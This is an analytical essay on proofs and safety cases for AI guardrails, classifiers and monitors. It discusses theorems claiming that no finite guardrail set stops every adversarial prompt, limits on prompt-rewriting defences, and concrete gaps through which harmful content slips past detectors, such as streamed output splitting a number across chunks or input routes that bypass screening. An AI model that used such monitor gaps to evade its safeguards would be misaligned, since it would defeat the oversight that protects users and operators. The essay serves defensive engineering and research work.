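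That paper extends the method to three possible answers, but its example is mistaken. It concludes that two graders of 25 comparisons cannot both be right more than half the time on every label. The published counts are consistent with an answer key that has 5, 15 and 5 items under the three labels, and with that key each grader would be right on at least 60% of the items under every label.

Agreement between classifiers never proves that they are right. In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) explains that unlabelled answers can establish that an evaluation is consistent, but establishing that it is true requires the answer key.

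### One figure from proofs, tests and assumptions

ScenicProver is a tool that combines different kinds of evidence about a system into a single lower bound on the probability that it behaves safely. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it on a simulated car that must brake before it gets too close to the car ahead.

The car estimates its distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The software takes the middle of the three readings.

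As in the earlier three-channel classifier, one bad reading cannot pull the middle reading far off, so when both guarantees apply, the result is accurate whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues prove this step in Lean. They also prove that the control software always brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. They use simulation only when at least one guarantee does not apply.

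This division gives a stronger guarantee from the same number of simulations. Suppose the proof covers 80% of driving situations and the engineers can run 1,000 simulations. If they sample from all situations and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the system works in at least 99.70% of situations. If they instead run all 1,000 on the 20% that the proof doesn't cover, again without a failure, the figure rises to 99.94%.

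ScenicProver then combines this figure with the evidence about the brakes. The researchers assume, with 99.9% confidence, that full braking slows the car as much as required at least 99% of the time. The tool adds the two probabilities and subtracts 1, which allows for the worst case, in which the failures never coincide. In the invented example, this gives 98.94%, and the result could not exceed the 99% assumed for the brakes. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent, which gives about 94.9%.

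In their case study, Vin and colleagues report a stronger guarantee than they could get by testing the whole system with the same computing time. The guarantee applies to the simulated car, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The sensor guarantees are also assumptions, like the thermometers' margins of error in Rushby's proof.

The result does not cover every single-sensor failure. The proof tolerates only one bad reading, and it already allows for the camera's to be bad. If the radar breaks in clear weather, only the laser still has a guarantee, and the radar and camera can together pull the middle reading far from the true distance.

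### A monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes FAME, a framework that turns written safety rules into small programs that monitor an AI system in operation. The paper presents FAME as a move from probabilistic performance to "provable safety". Its evidence comes from a simulated car whose camera software detects pedestrians.

Under the rule, once the software classifies an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the software failed the safety requirement 31 times without issuing a warning. The monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

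Yang and Wang designed the scenarios behind the 31 failures to expose known weaknesses, so those failures are not a random sample. Even if they were, we could be 95% confident only that the monitor catches more than about 81% of such failures. The results from the 100 ordinary scenarios are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the software had confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so neither case violated it. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor, and they propose a new rule that the software must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. The monitor can check this rule in a simulator, where it can look up which objects are real pedestrians, but on a road it would need another detector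 to identify them.

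## Theorems that no fixed set of guardrails is complete

Yang and Wang's remedy for the two failures their monitor missed was another rule. For language models, adding rules may never be enough. Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his proof in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June.

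Other researchers have proved limits on defences that rewrite prompts, on classifiers that approve changes to an AI system, and on programs that check other programs. Whether any of these results rules out a proof that a classifier has no blind spots depends on the result's premises.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms can prove every true statement of arithmetic without also proving false ones. Vassilev uses a version about the length of computer programs, which Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

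He assumes that an organisation's policy forbids certain prompts. Prompts can be any length, and infinitely many are forbidden, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. He treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement with a proposed proof and accepts the statement only if the proof is valid. The argument has five steps.

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits."
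2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the program outputs that *x* and stops.
4. This program is short. Suppose *n* is a million, which takes 20 bits to write down, and the rest of the program takes 50,000 bits. The total is 50,020 bits.
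5. If the program ever output a prompt, 50,020 bits would have been enough to produce something that supposedly takes more than a million. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker cannot confirm the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev infers that, for any policy, some prompts will evade it. He says in NIST's announcement that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeats the claim.

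### Objections to the popular reading

The proof does not support that conclusion. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, and a guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block a prompt. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains a particular 16-digit account number. There are infinitely many such prompts, but a guardrail that runs a simple text search blocks them all. Vassilev's theorem still holds, because once *n* is large enough, no checker can prove the statement about program length for any of these prompts.

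The third step has a related problem. A program that searches only the forbidden prompts must recognise them, and a procedure that recognises every forbidden prompt would itself be a complete guardrail. The program could search all strings instead, but then the contradiction would not depend on the policy.

A harmful prompt that a checker could not prove harmful would get through only if the system allowed prompts the checker could not decide. An operator could instead block every prompt the checker cannot prove harmless. The undecided cases would then cause false alarms rather than missed hazards.

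Vassilev repeats the argument for real models, which limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A list of all the forbidden ones would therefore be a complete guardrail. Nobody could compile that list, and Vassilev points out that the Earth lacks the resources to test every possible prompt. A proof about a whole region of inputs can sometimes avoid this practical obstacle.

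He also argues that human language is so ambiguous that people can hide harmful intent in endless ways. This is a good reason to expect guardrails to fail, but the formal proof doesn't use the argument and would work equally well for strings of random digits. Help Net Security cites high success rates for attacks on two commercial models, but those attacks involved retraining the models, so they are not evidence about attacks that use only prompts.

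Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage when they fail. The advice is sensible whether or not the proof supports it. He wants new exploits to take more resources to find than attackers have, and he notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find them.

### Defences that rewrite prompts

Some defences replace a dangerous prompt with a safer one before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that under certain conditions no such defence can have all three of these properties:

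- Continuity means that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Usefulness means that safe prompts go through unchanged.
- Completeness means that every prompt scores below the danger threshold after rewriting.

The proof assumes that the danger score also changes continuously, that safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece).

The simplest example is a line from 0 to 1 on which each prompt's position is its danger score and the threshold is 0.5. Prompts below 0.5, such as those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999, are safe, so the defence leaves them unchanged. Because the defence is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged. That prompt's score is not below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete.

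Giving up any one of the three properties removes the conflict, as three simple defences on this line show.

| Defence | Continuous | Useful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every prompt unchanged | yes | yes | no |
| Move every prompt to 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Move only prompts at 0.5 or above to 0 | no | yes | yes |

The basic theorem guarantees a failure only where the score exactly equals the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this failure is harmless if the model responds harmlessly at that score, for example by politely refusing.

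The theorem also requires the defence to leave safe prompts exactly unchanged. Suppose the defence on the line moves everything above 0.5 down to 0.5 and then reduces every score by 2%. This defence is continuous, changes no safe prompt's score by more than 0.01, and leaves no score above 0.49. Bhatt and colleagues extend their result to defences that may change safe scores slightly, but that version guarantees only that some prompt ends up close to the threshold, possibly on the safe side.

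A stronger theorem gives conditions under which prompts remain clearly unsafe. If a defence never moves two prompts further apart and leaves a prompt on the threshold unchanged, it can move any prompt at distance *d* from that one by at most 2*d*. If the score also changes by at most 1 per unit of distance along the path of the rewrite, the defence can lower the score by at most 2*d*. A prompt whose score exceeds the threshold by more than 2*d* therefore stays unsafe. The theorem applies only where the score rises much faster in some directions than in those the defence moves prompts.

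### The version for finite sets, and what Lean checked

Real prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so they do not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of measured scores fits some continuous function on a connected space. That is true, but the point where the defence must fail may then lie between real prompts, at an input that no user could type.

They also prove a version for finite sets, which needs no continuity. If a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must map at least two different prompts to the same one. For example, if it replaces a dangerous request with "What is the weather today?", the model receives the same text as it would from a user who really asks about the weather. Any record of the attack therefore has to come from before the rewrite. The defence is still complete and useful, and the researchers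 describe this merging as how such a defence works rather than as a failure.

Bhatt and colleagues report verifying their theory in Lean, in 46 files with about 360 theorems and no missing proofs. This is strong evidence that the conclusions follow from the stated conditions. Lean can't check whether real prompts and defences meet those conditions.

A theorem can be correctly proved and still apply to nothing. One of the verified files contains an example, an earlier version of the stronger theorem that allows for the score's steepest slope in any direction instead of its slope along the path of the rewrite. No score can rise faster than its own steepest slope, so no prompt meets that version's condition.

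The paper's experiments also show how much the theorem depends on continuity. The researchers scored replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, on a grid that sorts prompts by how indirect they are and how strongly they claim authority. Of the 82 squares with data, 66 were unsafe. A simulated defence that could move prompts by up to eight squares left none unsafe. This defence makes sudden jumps, so its success does not contradict the theorem.

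To test the stronger theorem, they simulated a smooth defence that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the score falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three squares would remain unsafe. Those three did, along with 65 others, which is unsurprising because the defence hardly lowers the score.

The introduction discusses classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as one type of defence, but the paper's stated scope excludes blocklists, discrete classifiers and systems that may reject a prompt. The theorem therefore does not cover a guardrail classifier that blocks whatever it flags.

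### Classifiers and verifiers for systems that change themselves

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. A gate accepts or rejects each change. The aim is to keep the total risk from unsafe changes finite while accepting safe changes indefinitely.

A classifier has difficulty accepting safe changes while rejecting unsafe ones if the two can look alike to it. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the classifier may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. To accept no unsafe changes, it must reject everything, because an unsafe change can get any score that a safe one can.

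Scrivens proves that a classifier cannot achieve both aims if its permitted risk at step *n* shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1. This result does not apply to some schedules where the risk shrinks more slowly, but even then the number of safe changes a classifier can accept grows very slowly. He acknowledges that a classifier may be good enough for a system that will make only about a hundred changes.

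He contrasts this with a verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. Suppose a robot stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle in 100 specified scenarios, and each unit of change in its parameters shifts its path by at most 4 metres. Any change of less than 0.5 units shifts the path by less than 2 metres, so the robot can't hit an obstacle in those scenarios. The verifier can accept all such changes with no risk in the 100 scenarios, but its guarantee doesn't cover any others.

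Like a classifier, this verifier is a yes-or-no rule with a threshold, since it accepts changes smaller than 0.5 units. The limit does not apply to it because none of those changes is unsafe, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap in that range. A classifier that received the size of the change as its input could apply the same rule. The limit depends on whether the gate's information separates safe changes from unsafe ones, and Scrivens lists perfect separation among the cases his theorem does not cover.

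The limit on how much a change can matter is harder to prove for a language model. In a test on GPT-2, Scrivens defined a change as safe if it kept a measure of the model's prediction error below twice its starting value. All 50 changes he sampled from the accepted region were safe. But he had estimated the limit from samples and multiplied it by five as a precaution, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. The test alone gives 95% confidence only that more than about 94% of such changes are safe.

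### Rice's theorem and programs that check programs

According to Rice's theorem, no single algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not rule out proving that one particular program has the property, or checking every input in a finite set if the program is certain to finish on each one.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies related mathematics to AI agents that write programs. In his example, a gatekeeper must decide whether a program will ever open a safe. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any realistic test run would find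 nothing wrong. By contrast, a program with no instruction for opening the safe is easy to certify.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checkable set of rules can certify all safe programs without also certifying an unsafe one. For every reliable set of rules, there is a safe program, about as long as the rules themselves, that they fail to certify. A gatekeeper who runs only programs certified by reliable rules therefore never runs an unsafe one, but refuses some safe ones. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from specially constructed programs rather than typical ones.

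A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until time runs out. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Limited memory also makes the question decidable, but only in principle. A machine with just 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and checking them all could take far too long.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that finite hardware does not avoid the problem. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether some finite structure satisfies it. But the theorem allows structures of any finite size. If the size is fixed, as it is for a particular machine, an exhaustive search would eventually give the answer.

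A guardrail classifier is easier to verify than an arbitrary program. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation on inputs of limited length, and complete verifiers already exist for common types of network.

### A guarantee that none of these theorems refutes

Suppose two detectors independently search a chatbot's replies for a particular 16-digit account number and block any reply that contains it. The hazard set is all replies containing that number. Both detectors flag every reply in the set, so it has double coverage and the single-failure guarantee holds, meaning that if either detector fails, the other still blocks all of these replies.

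Vassilev's unprovable statements don't affect this guarantee, because neither detector needs to know the length of any program. The detectors block text instead of rewriting it, so the theorem of Bhatt and colleagues doesn't apply. Replies with and without the number never overlap, which avoids the limit Scrivens proved. Both searches finish on every reply, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the guarantee. The system is useful because it lets all other replies through.

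The guarantee does not cover a reply that spells out the number in words. If the designers want to block every reply that reveals the number in any form, they have no exact test for such replies, just as they have none for harmful text in general. They could still avoid missing hazards by flagging more than necessary, for instance every reply that mentions any number. The extreme version is a classifier that blocks everything, which none of these theorems rules out.

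Overblocking can be acceptable when harmless uses are easy to identify. Pérez-Acle suggests that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For example, a company might let an AI agent run only programs that can read a customer database but not change it. This rule would block some harmless programs that write to the database, but the company would not have to predict what every possible program might do.

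Designers who use a fixed hazard set can also follow Vassilev's advice to keep updating. If a red team finds a harmful reply outside the set, such as one with the number written in words, the designers can add all replies of that kind. They then have to check double coverage again, because both detectors search only for digits and would miss all the added replies.

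## Where the proved model and the deployed system differ

Suppose a chatbot's designers prove that the two detectors flag every complete reply containing a 16-digit account number. Once installed, the chatbot sends its replies to the user in pieces as it writes them, and each detector searches one piece at a time. If the first eight digits end one piece and the other eight begin the next, neither detector finds the number and it leaks, even though both detectors are working and the proof contains no mistake.

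A third copy of the detector would miss the number too. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem either, because the proof is still true of the system it describes. To find the problem, someone has to compare that system with the one in use.

### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

Messages can bypass the classifiers if a developer adds a new input type, such as voice notes, and connects it directly to the language model. File uploads already bypass screening in Google's Model Armor integration. The proof assumes that each detector flags everything in its region. A bypass makes this false for every detector at once, but the theorem covers the loss of only one.

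Operators can detect unscreened messages by comparing the number of prompts the language model answered with the number of verdicts each detector recorded. Comparing the detectors with one another won't reveal the gap, since they all miss the same messages. If the language model answered 1,000,000 prompts yesterday and each detector recorded 985,000 verdicts, 15,000 prompts went unscreened. The first figure has to come from the language model's own records, because a message that bypasses the screening service is also missing from that service's records. Similarly, if a camera takes 30 pictures a second, the classifier should return 108,000 results an hour, and a lower number means that pictures are getting lost before they reach it.

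Operators can also test each route by sending a message that every detector should flag. This finds a bypass even on a route that carries only a few messages a day, where it would hardly affect the totals. The list of routes may itself be wrong. AI laboratories have made similar mistakes about connections in test environments, and in 2026 they disclosed that environments they had believed to be isolated were not.

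### Changed preprocessing and thresholds

Preprocessing is what the software does to an input before the classifier receives it, such as resizing an image or removing formatting from text. A certificate usually covers the processed input, so changing the preprocessing can shrink the detection region even if the classifier stays the same.

The toy classifier with the score 2*a* + *b* had a threshold of 1.0, and its lowest score on a hazard was 1.1, at *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.3. Suppose a software update makes the sensor report *a* at 80% of its former value. The lowest score falls to 2 × 0.32 + 0.3 = 0.94, and the classifier now misses about 0.27% of the hazard region, so 100 random tests would probably not find a miss.

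Replaying the lowest-scoring hazard would find the fault immediately, because its score has dropped from 1.1 to 0.94. Engineers can store a few such inputs with their original scores and run them through the whole system after every change. They have to store raw sensor data, because already preprocessed inputs would not test the preprocessing step.

Someone may also raise the threshold to reduce complaints about false alarms, without knowing that a proof depends on it. The system can check for this by comparing its threshold with the one in the certificate each time it starts.

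### A retrained model with an old certificate

A certificate covers one particular set of weights, so after developers retrain a classifier, the old certificate is still correct about the version they replaced but doesn't cover the new one. For example, if retraining changes the toy classifier's score to 1.5*a* + 1.2*b*, the classifier may make fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs, but its lowest score on a hazard is now 0.96.

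The certificate still holds if the weights change by a small enough amount. Neither *a* nor *b* exceeds 1, so the score can't fall by more than the total change in the two weights. Since the original margin was 0.1, any total change below 0.1 is safe. Here the weights changed by 0.5 and 0.2, well over that limit. Such limits are hard to prove for deep networks, so the engineer will usually have to run the verifier again.

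Engineers can detect an unannounced change with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. If anything in the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. The certificate records the hashes of the weights, the preprocessing code and the threshold settings, and the system does not start if the hashes of the installed files differ.

A customer who uses a classifier over the internet can't inspect its files. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann writes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it applies to the system they are dealing with. She mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but says such techniques need further work. Meanwhile, the customer can replay stored inputs and look for different scores, which would show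 that something has changed. Identical scores on a few inputs don't prove that the model is the same.

### New kinds of hazard

If a new hazard appears after the designers have finished their list, the proof's premise about which hazards exist is false. Suppose they listed pedestrians, cyclists and cars before electric scooters became common. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but may travel at 25 kilometres per hour. The detectors might miss the rider, or might classify the rider as a pedestrian, in which case the car would plan for someone moving at walking pace.

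Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argues in a comment on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post that defends safety proofs for cars, that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the system would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance. He notes that companies keep introducing new forms of personal transport and that their users move in highly variable ways.

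Ammann wants monitoring tools that check during operation whether new observations fit the mathematical model of the environment, and report any that don't. They would help when a new hazard produces unusual sensor readings. But Dietterich considers it impossible to guarantee that a network's internal representation will separate unfamiliar things from familiar ones, so the monitor could classify a new hazard as normal.

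Investigators also have to study accidents and near misses and determine whether each one was in the hazard set. If an event was in the set and no detector flagged it, the fault lies in the detectors or in the assumptions about how they fail. If it was not in the set, the designers have to add it and check that at least two detectors cover it.

### An alarm that nobody acts on in time

A hazard can also cause harm when all five premises hold. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop. If a detector flags an obstacle 50 metres ahead, the car must start braking within about 0.8 seconds to avoid it. If a software update increases the delay between the flag and the braking to one second, the car hits the obstacle at about 23 kilometres per hour.

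The coverage theorem's conclusion was true throughout, because a working detector flagged the obstacle. Proving that people are protected requires a sixth premise, that the response comes in time.

With human reviewers, the delay can be far longer. If a service handles 100,000 messages a day and flags 2% of them, its reviewers receive 2,000 alarms a day. A team that can check 500 a day falls behind by 1,500 each day, so after a week 10,500 messages are waiting, which is three weeks' work. If users can read those messages before they are reviewed, the alarms give them little protection.

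Dietterich recommends the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something an organisation must maintain after deployment. He says the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the team responsible for that maintenance. These don't change the code, so hashes and stored inputs would not detect them, but an unannounced drill would. In the drill, the operator inserts a test hazard and measures how long the car takes to brake or the service takes to block the message. The slowest response matters more than the average, since an average delay of half a second may include a few delays of two seconds.

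### Faults in formally verified software

Bugs that other researchers have found in formally verified software are evidence of where such mismatches arise. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Eleven came from the code that connects the verified programs to the network and the disk, or from the libraries and memory this code relies on. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

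The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules that keep the servers consistent with one another, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. So the proofs worked where they applied, and the remaining problems came mostly from a few hundred lines of surrounding code and specification.

One server crashed when it received only part of a client's request, because its code could only handle requests that arrived in one piece. The detectors that missed the account number had a similar problem. Another server, when restarting after a crash, treated any failure to open its saved data as if no data existed, so a temporary error could make it respond to users as if they had no earlier work. A program that treats an unavailable text filter as "nothing harmful found" has the same flaw.

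Fonseca and colleagues exposed a gap in the specification of a system called IronFleet by changing seven lines of its code, which disabled its protection against carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the protection. Even so, a customer who expected it could easily have been misled.

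Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. But later work found a similar pattern in a different kind of software. CompCert, a verified compiler, translates human-written code into instructions for a processor. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), none of the problems found in CompCert were in its verified parts, and most were in the unverified last stage, which writes out the processor instructions.

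The pattern recurred in 2026 with lean-zip, a file-compression program verified in Lean. A post on kirancodes.me describes how an AI agent tested it over a weekend with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. It also found a way to make lean-zip unavailable through a part that nobody had verified. Both bugs were outside what the proofs covered (jmason.ie, 2026).

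In cryptographic software, faults have been reported in specifications and proofs as well as in unverified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries whose developers use formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), reports two bugs in a mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof that the documentation claimed was complete. Its *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) adds a false assumption about processor instructions that made some proofs unsound. These are a critic's accounts, but they are a reason not to assume that every fault will be outside the verified code.

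Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the developer's own account of such proofs, states that a proof about the source code is not an unconditional proof about the program people run, because users still have to trust the verification tools, the compilers and any unverified code. Reviewers do, however, have much less code to worry about. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter.

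This evidence favours testing a safety classifier's connections to the rest of the system as well as its network. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found, partly by duplicating and reordering messages and simulating disk errors. An engineer can similarly send a classifier delayed, repeated, shortened or empty sensor data and see how the rest of the system handles the result.

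They also recommend negative testing, in which engineers deliberately break the program and check that verification then fails. For the four-detector system, an engineer can delete any one of the table's twelve "flags" entries and rerun the coverage check, which should report that a hazard now depends on a single detector. If the check still passes, it is not testing double coverage.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

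Some researchers hope to extend proofs from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The no-blind-spot proof is a small example. Its world model consists of the detection regions and the possible failures, its specification is that a working detector flags every hazard, and its verifier is the coverage check.

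Andrew Dickson objects that mathematical proofs apply to symbols rather than physical things, and that we lack the models and measurements needed to connect the two for the most serious threats. For example, to prove that a DNA sequence cannot harm people, we would need an accurate model of the human body. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Dickson also points to the Perseverance Mars mission, where engineers used formal verification on the landing computer. They could show that its design was free of certain errors, but not that the spacecraft would land safely.

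Some advocates reply that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify instead of having to verify existing ones. They also expect AI to do much of the work of finding proofs. Dickson accepts that AI may help with proofs, but argues that building the model and writing the specification are harder.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* makes a much narrower claim, proposing to prove only that a car will behave safely if Newton's laws and the post's other assumptions hold. The plan starts with a verified operating-system core and adds measured failure rates for the sensors. The driving rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe distances, right of way and similar matters. Simple verified code would block any neural-network command that broke those rules.

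One critic of the post, then titled *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, replies that the proof applies to an extremely simplified toy world. A car with perfect sensors could still crash if its software underestimated how slippery the road was or misread the road's layout. Another commenter doubts that simple code can supervise a neural network in this way. The car may drive badly if the code allows only actions it can prove safe, but the proof fails if the code allows more. The post's author considers this the hardest part of the plan but not impossible.

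The discussion also shows how easily people can overstate a guarantee. The post originally claimed that cars following the rules would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After the critic objected, the author changed "have" to "cause". That claim is far weaker, because a car may hit a child who runs into the road and still not have caused the accident under the rules.

Dietterich suggests calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" ("modulo" means roughly "apart from") and measuring its progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The post's author liked the idea and renamed the post. The suggestion is useful because it shifts the dispute from the word "proof" to particular assumptions. Engineers can make an assumption about how well a car brakes on a wet road more precise by testing it, but nobody knows how to do the same for the claim that a text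 will never help anyone cause harm.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that this does not replace work on AI safety. It also argues that developing such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also led Britain's best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann, the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

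The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency cancelled its £18 million machine-learning project because AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and he thought ordinary development would soon supply many of the capabilities the project would have built. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned call for applications that control physical equipment and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. She says international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

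ARIA opened its latest *Safeguarded AI* call on 4 September 2026. It is seeking teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under explicit assumptions. A separate team will test each system by attacking it. Proposals for the current round are due by 31 October, and ARIA plans to notify applicants on 30 November.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not say that verifying physical systems had failed. But success with security software would not answer Dickson's objection, because a program is much easier to model than a human body or a busy street. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to fields such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

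### A guarantee for the four-detector system

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines proofs about separate parts of a system without hiding their assumptions. Engineers write a contract for each part, stating what it guarantees and under what conditions. Detector A's contract might be that it flags hazards 1, 2 and 3 within 0.2 seconds, provided it receives complete sensor data and runs the certified files. Another part then has to guarantee complete data, or the engineers have to list that assumption as a premise and find evidence for it.

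The contracts also have to fit together. Suppose a text gateway passes on damaged messages because its designers assume the classifier will reject them, while the classifier's designers assume the gateway has already removed them. Each part fulfils its own contract, but damaged messages get through. Writing down both assumptions reveals the gap before the system is in use.

Engineers can present the whole argument as a safety case, a document that links each claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. A template provides the claims, and the engineer fills in the evidence. In the invented case below, one alarm is enough to trigger a response, so the claim is that throughout the coming year, at least one working detector will flag each hazard the system is meant to catch.

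| Premise | Evidence | Check that would show it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| The six listed hazards are the right ones | Hazard analysis, accident records and attacks by a red team | An accident or near miss that matches none of the six |
| Each installed detector flags the hazards in its column | A certificate for each of the twelve "flags" entries, with hashes of the installed files | A different hash, a changed score on a stored input, or fewer verdicts than inputs |
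| At least two detectors cover every hazard | A count of the "flags" entries in each row | A recount after any change that finds fewer than two in a row |
| A faulty detector falls silent and leaves the others unaffected | Tests in which engineers cut the power or corrupt the data | A detector that flags an empty scene, or a fault that changes another detector's output |
| No two detectors are faulty at the same time | Failure records, wiring diagrams and daily tests | A test that finds two faulty detectors at once |

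If each of the five premises holds with a probability of at least 0.98, then by the union bound the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 0.02, or 0.10. The conclusion therefore holds with a probability of at least 0.90, whether or not the premises are independent.

The remaining 0.10 is an upper limit on the chance that the guarantee fails at some point during the year, not a miss rate. Such a failure might affect one hazard briefly or all six for months. Sometimes the conclusion holds even though a premise is false. For example, if a faulty detector sounds constant false alarms instead of falling silent, the other detectors still flag every hazard.

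Reaching a probability of 0.98 for each premise is difficult. Suppose each detector fails independently once in 10,000 hours, and a daily test finds every fault, which is then repaired immediately. The chance that two detectors are faulty at once during the year is a little over 1%, within the 2% limit. With weekly tests, it rises to about 8%. Even with daily tests, a shared power supply that fails once in 50 years adds about 2 percentage points, enough to exceed the limit.

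The engineer must also divide the certificates' 2% among all twelve. If the split is equal, each certificate's chance of being wrong must be below about 0.17%. Most of the doubt may come from a shared source, such as a bug in the verifier, so checking the certificates with a second verifier would be worthwhile.

The 0.98 for the list of hazards can only be a judgement. Accident records help if the system works in a familiar place, such as a fenced warehouse with trained staff, but are little help with machines or habits that don't exist yet. Anything close to 0.98 would be hard to justify for a text classifier that has to recognise harm in general. Lowering this figure lowers the final bound by the same amount, so with 0.70 for the hazard list and 0.98 for each of the other four premises, the bound falls to 0.62.

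The conclusion so far is only that a detector flags the hazard. To claim that the system also responds in time, the engineer has to add the sixth premise, with timed drills as evidence. If that premise also has a probability of at least 0.98, the lower bound on the probability of the larger claim is 0.88.
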